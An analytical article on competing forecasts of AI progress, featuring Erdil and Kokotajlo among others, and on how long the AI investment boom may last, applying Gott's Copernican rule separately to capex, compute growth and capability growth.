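Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI research can speed up so much without more chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of this at 10-20% over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher figure. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it above 50%. Erdil still expects AI to become more capable, and he makes two predictions that will be easy to check. He expects that by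 the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the platform Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Opinions about AI have changed so quickly that any single forecast date deserves little confidence. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take a decade to work properly. Two months later he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin observes that since 2022 people have repeatedly predicted that AI progress would stall, and that it has not.

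The difference between 2030 and 2050 matters a great deal to investors. If Patel is right, chips bought in 2027 could be doing the work of top experts before they wear out. If progress follows the panel's median forecast, investors will have to recover the cost of several generations of chips from narrower work. Neither forecast implies that capability will stop improving soon.

### A baseline for how long the boom will last

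When forecasts disagree this much, it helps to start with a rule that doesn't depend on them. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed one in 1993. If we are observing something at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that between a quarter and three-quarters of that life is already over.

ChatGPT appeared four years ago. If the boom is between one-quarter and three-quarters over, it will last another 1.3 to 12 years, and Gott's rule gives that range a 50% chance. Under the same rule, the chance that the boom lasts at least t more years is 4 / (4 + t), so it has a 20% chance of ending within one year and a 50% chance of ending within four.

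This is a weak forecast, because it would be the same for any four-year-old boom. It also depends on the starting date. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, lowers the chance of an ending within a year from 20% to about 7%. And people are more likely to ask how long a boom will last after share prices fall, so the moment of asking isn't really random. The rule is useful mainly as a starting point. Evidence should then move the estimate in a different direction for each of the three endings.

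**Investment.** The chance that annual capex falls in 2027 should be well below 20%. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta kept spending at their third-quarter 2026 pace, they would spend $840 billion in 2027, at least $100 billion more than in 2026. They have also ordered chips and started buildings that will take a year or more to deliver or complete.

After 2027, the chance of a fall in spending should be higher than Gott's rule gives. The companies will depend more on outside money, and analysts expect spending to be flat, so even a small disappointment would produce a fall. If the chance is 25% in each year from 2028 to 2030, the chance of at least one fall is 58%, compared with 38% under Gott's rule.

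**Compute.** The upper end of the rule's range is impossible, because a lab whose compute grew fourfold a year for 12 years would have almost 17 million times as much as today. The labs' growing share of the world's chips should slow this growth by about 2029, and flat capex would slow it sooner. Existing orders make the growth less likely to end in 2027, because much of that year's capacity is already under construction. The chance that it ends by 2030 is much higher than the rule's 50%.

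AI capabilities were growing long before ChatGPT, which is a reason to base forecasts on the longer history and assign a lower yearly chance that the growth will end. Orders placed in 2026 will also give labs more compute for at least two years, and AI is already speeding up some of their research. Financing trouble would affect capability last. But progress could slow even with enough chips and money if training on mathematics and code stopped making models better at other work. Labs might discover this only after paying for the next generation of data centres.
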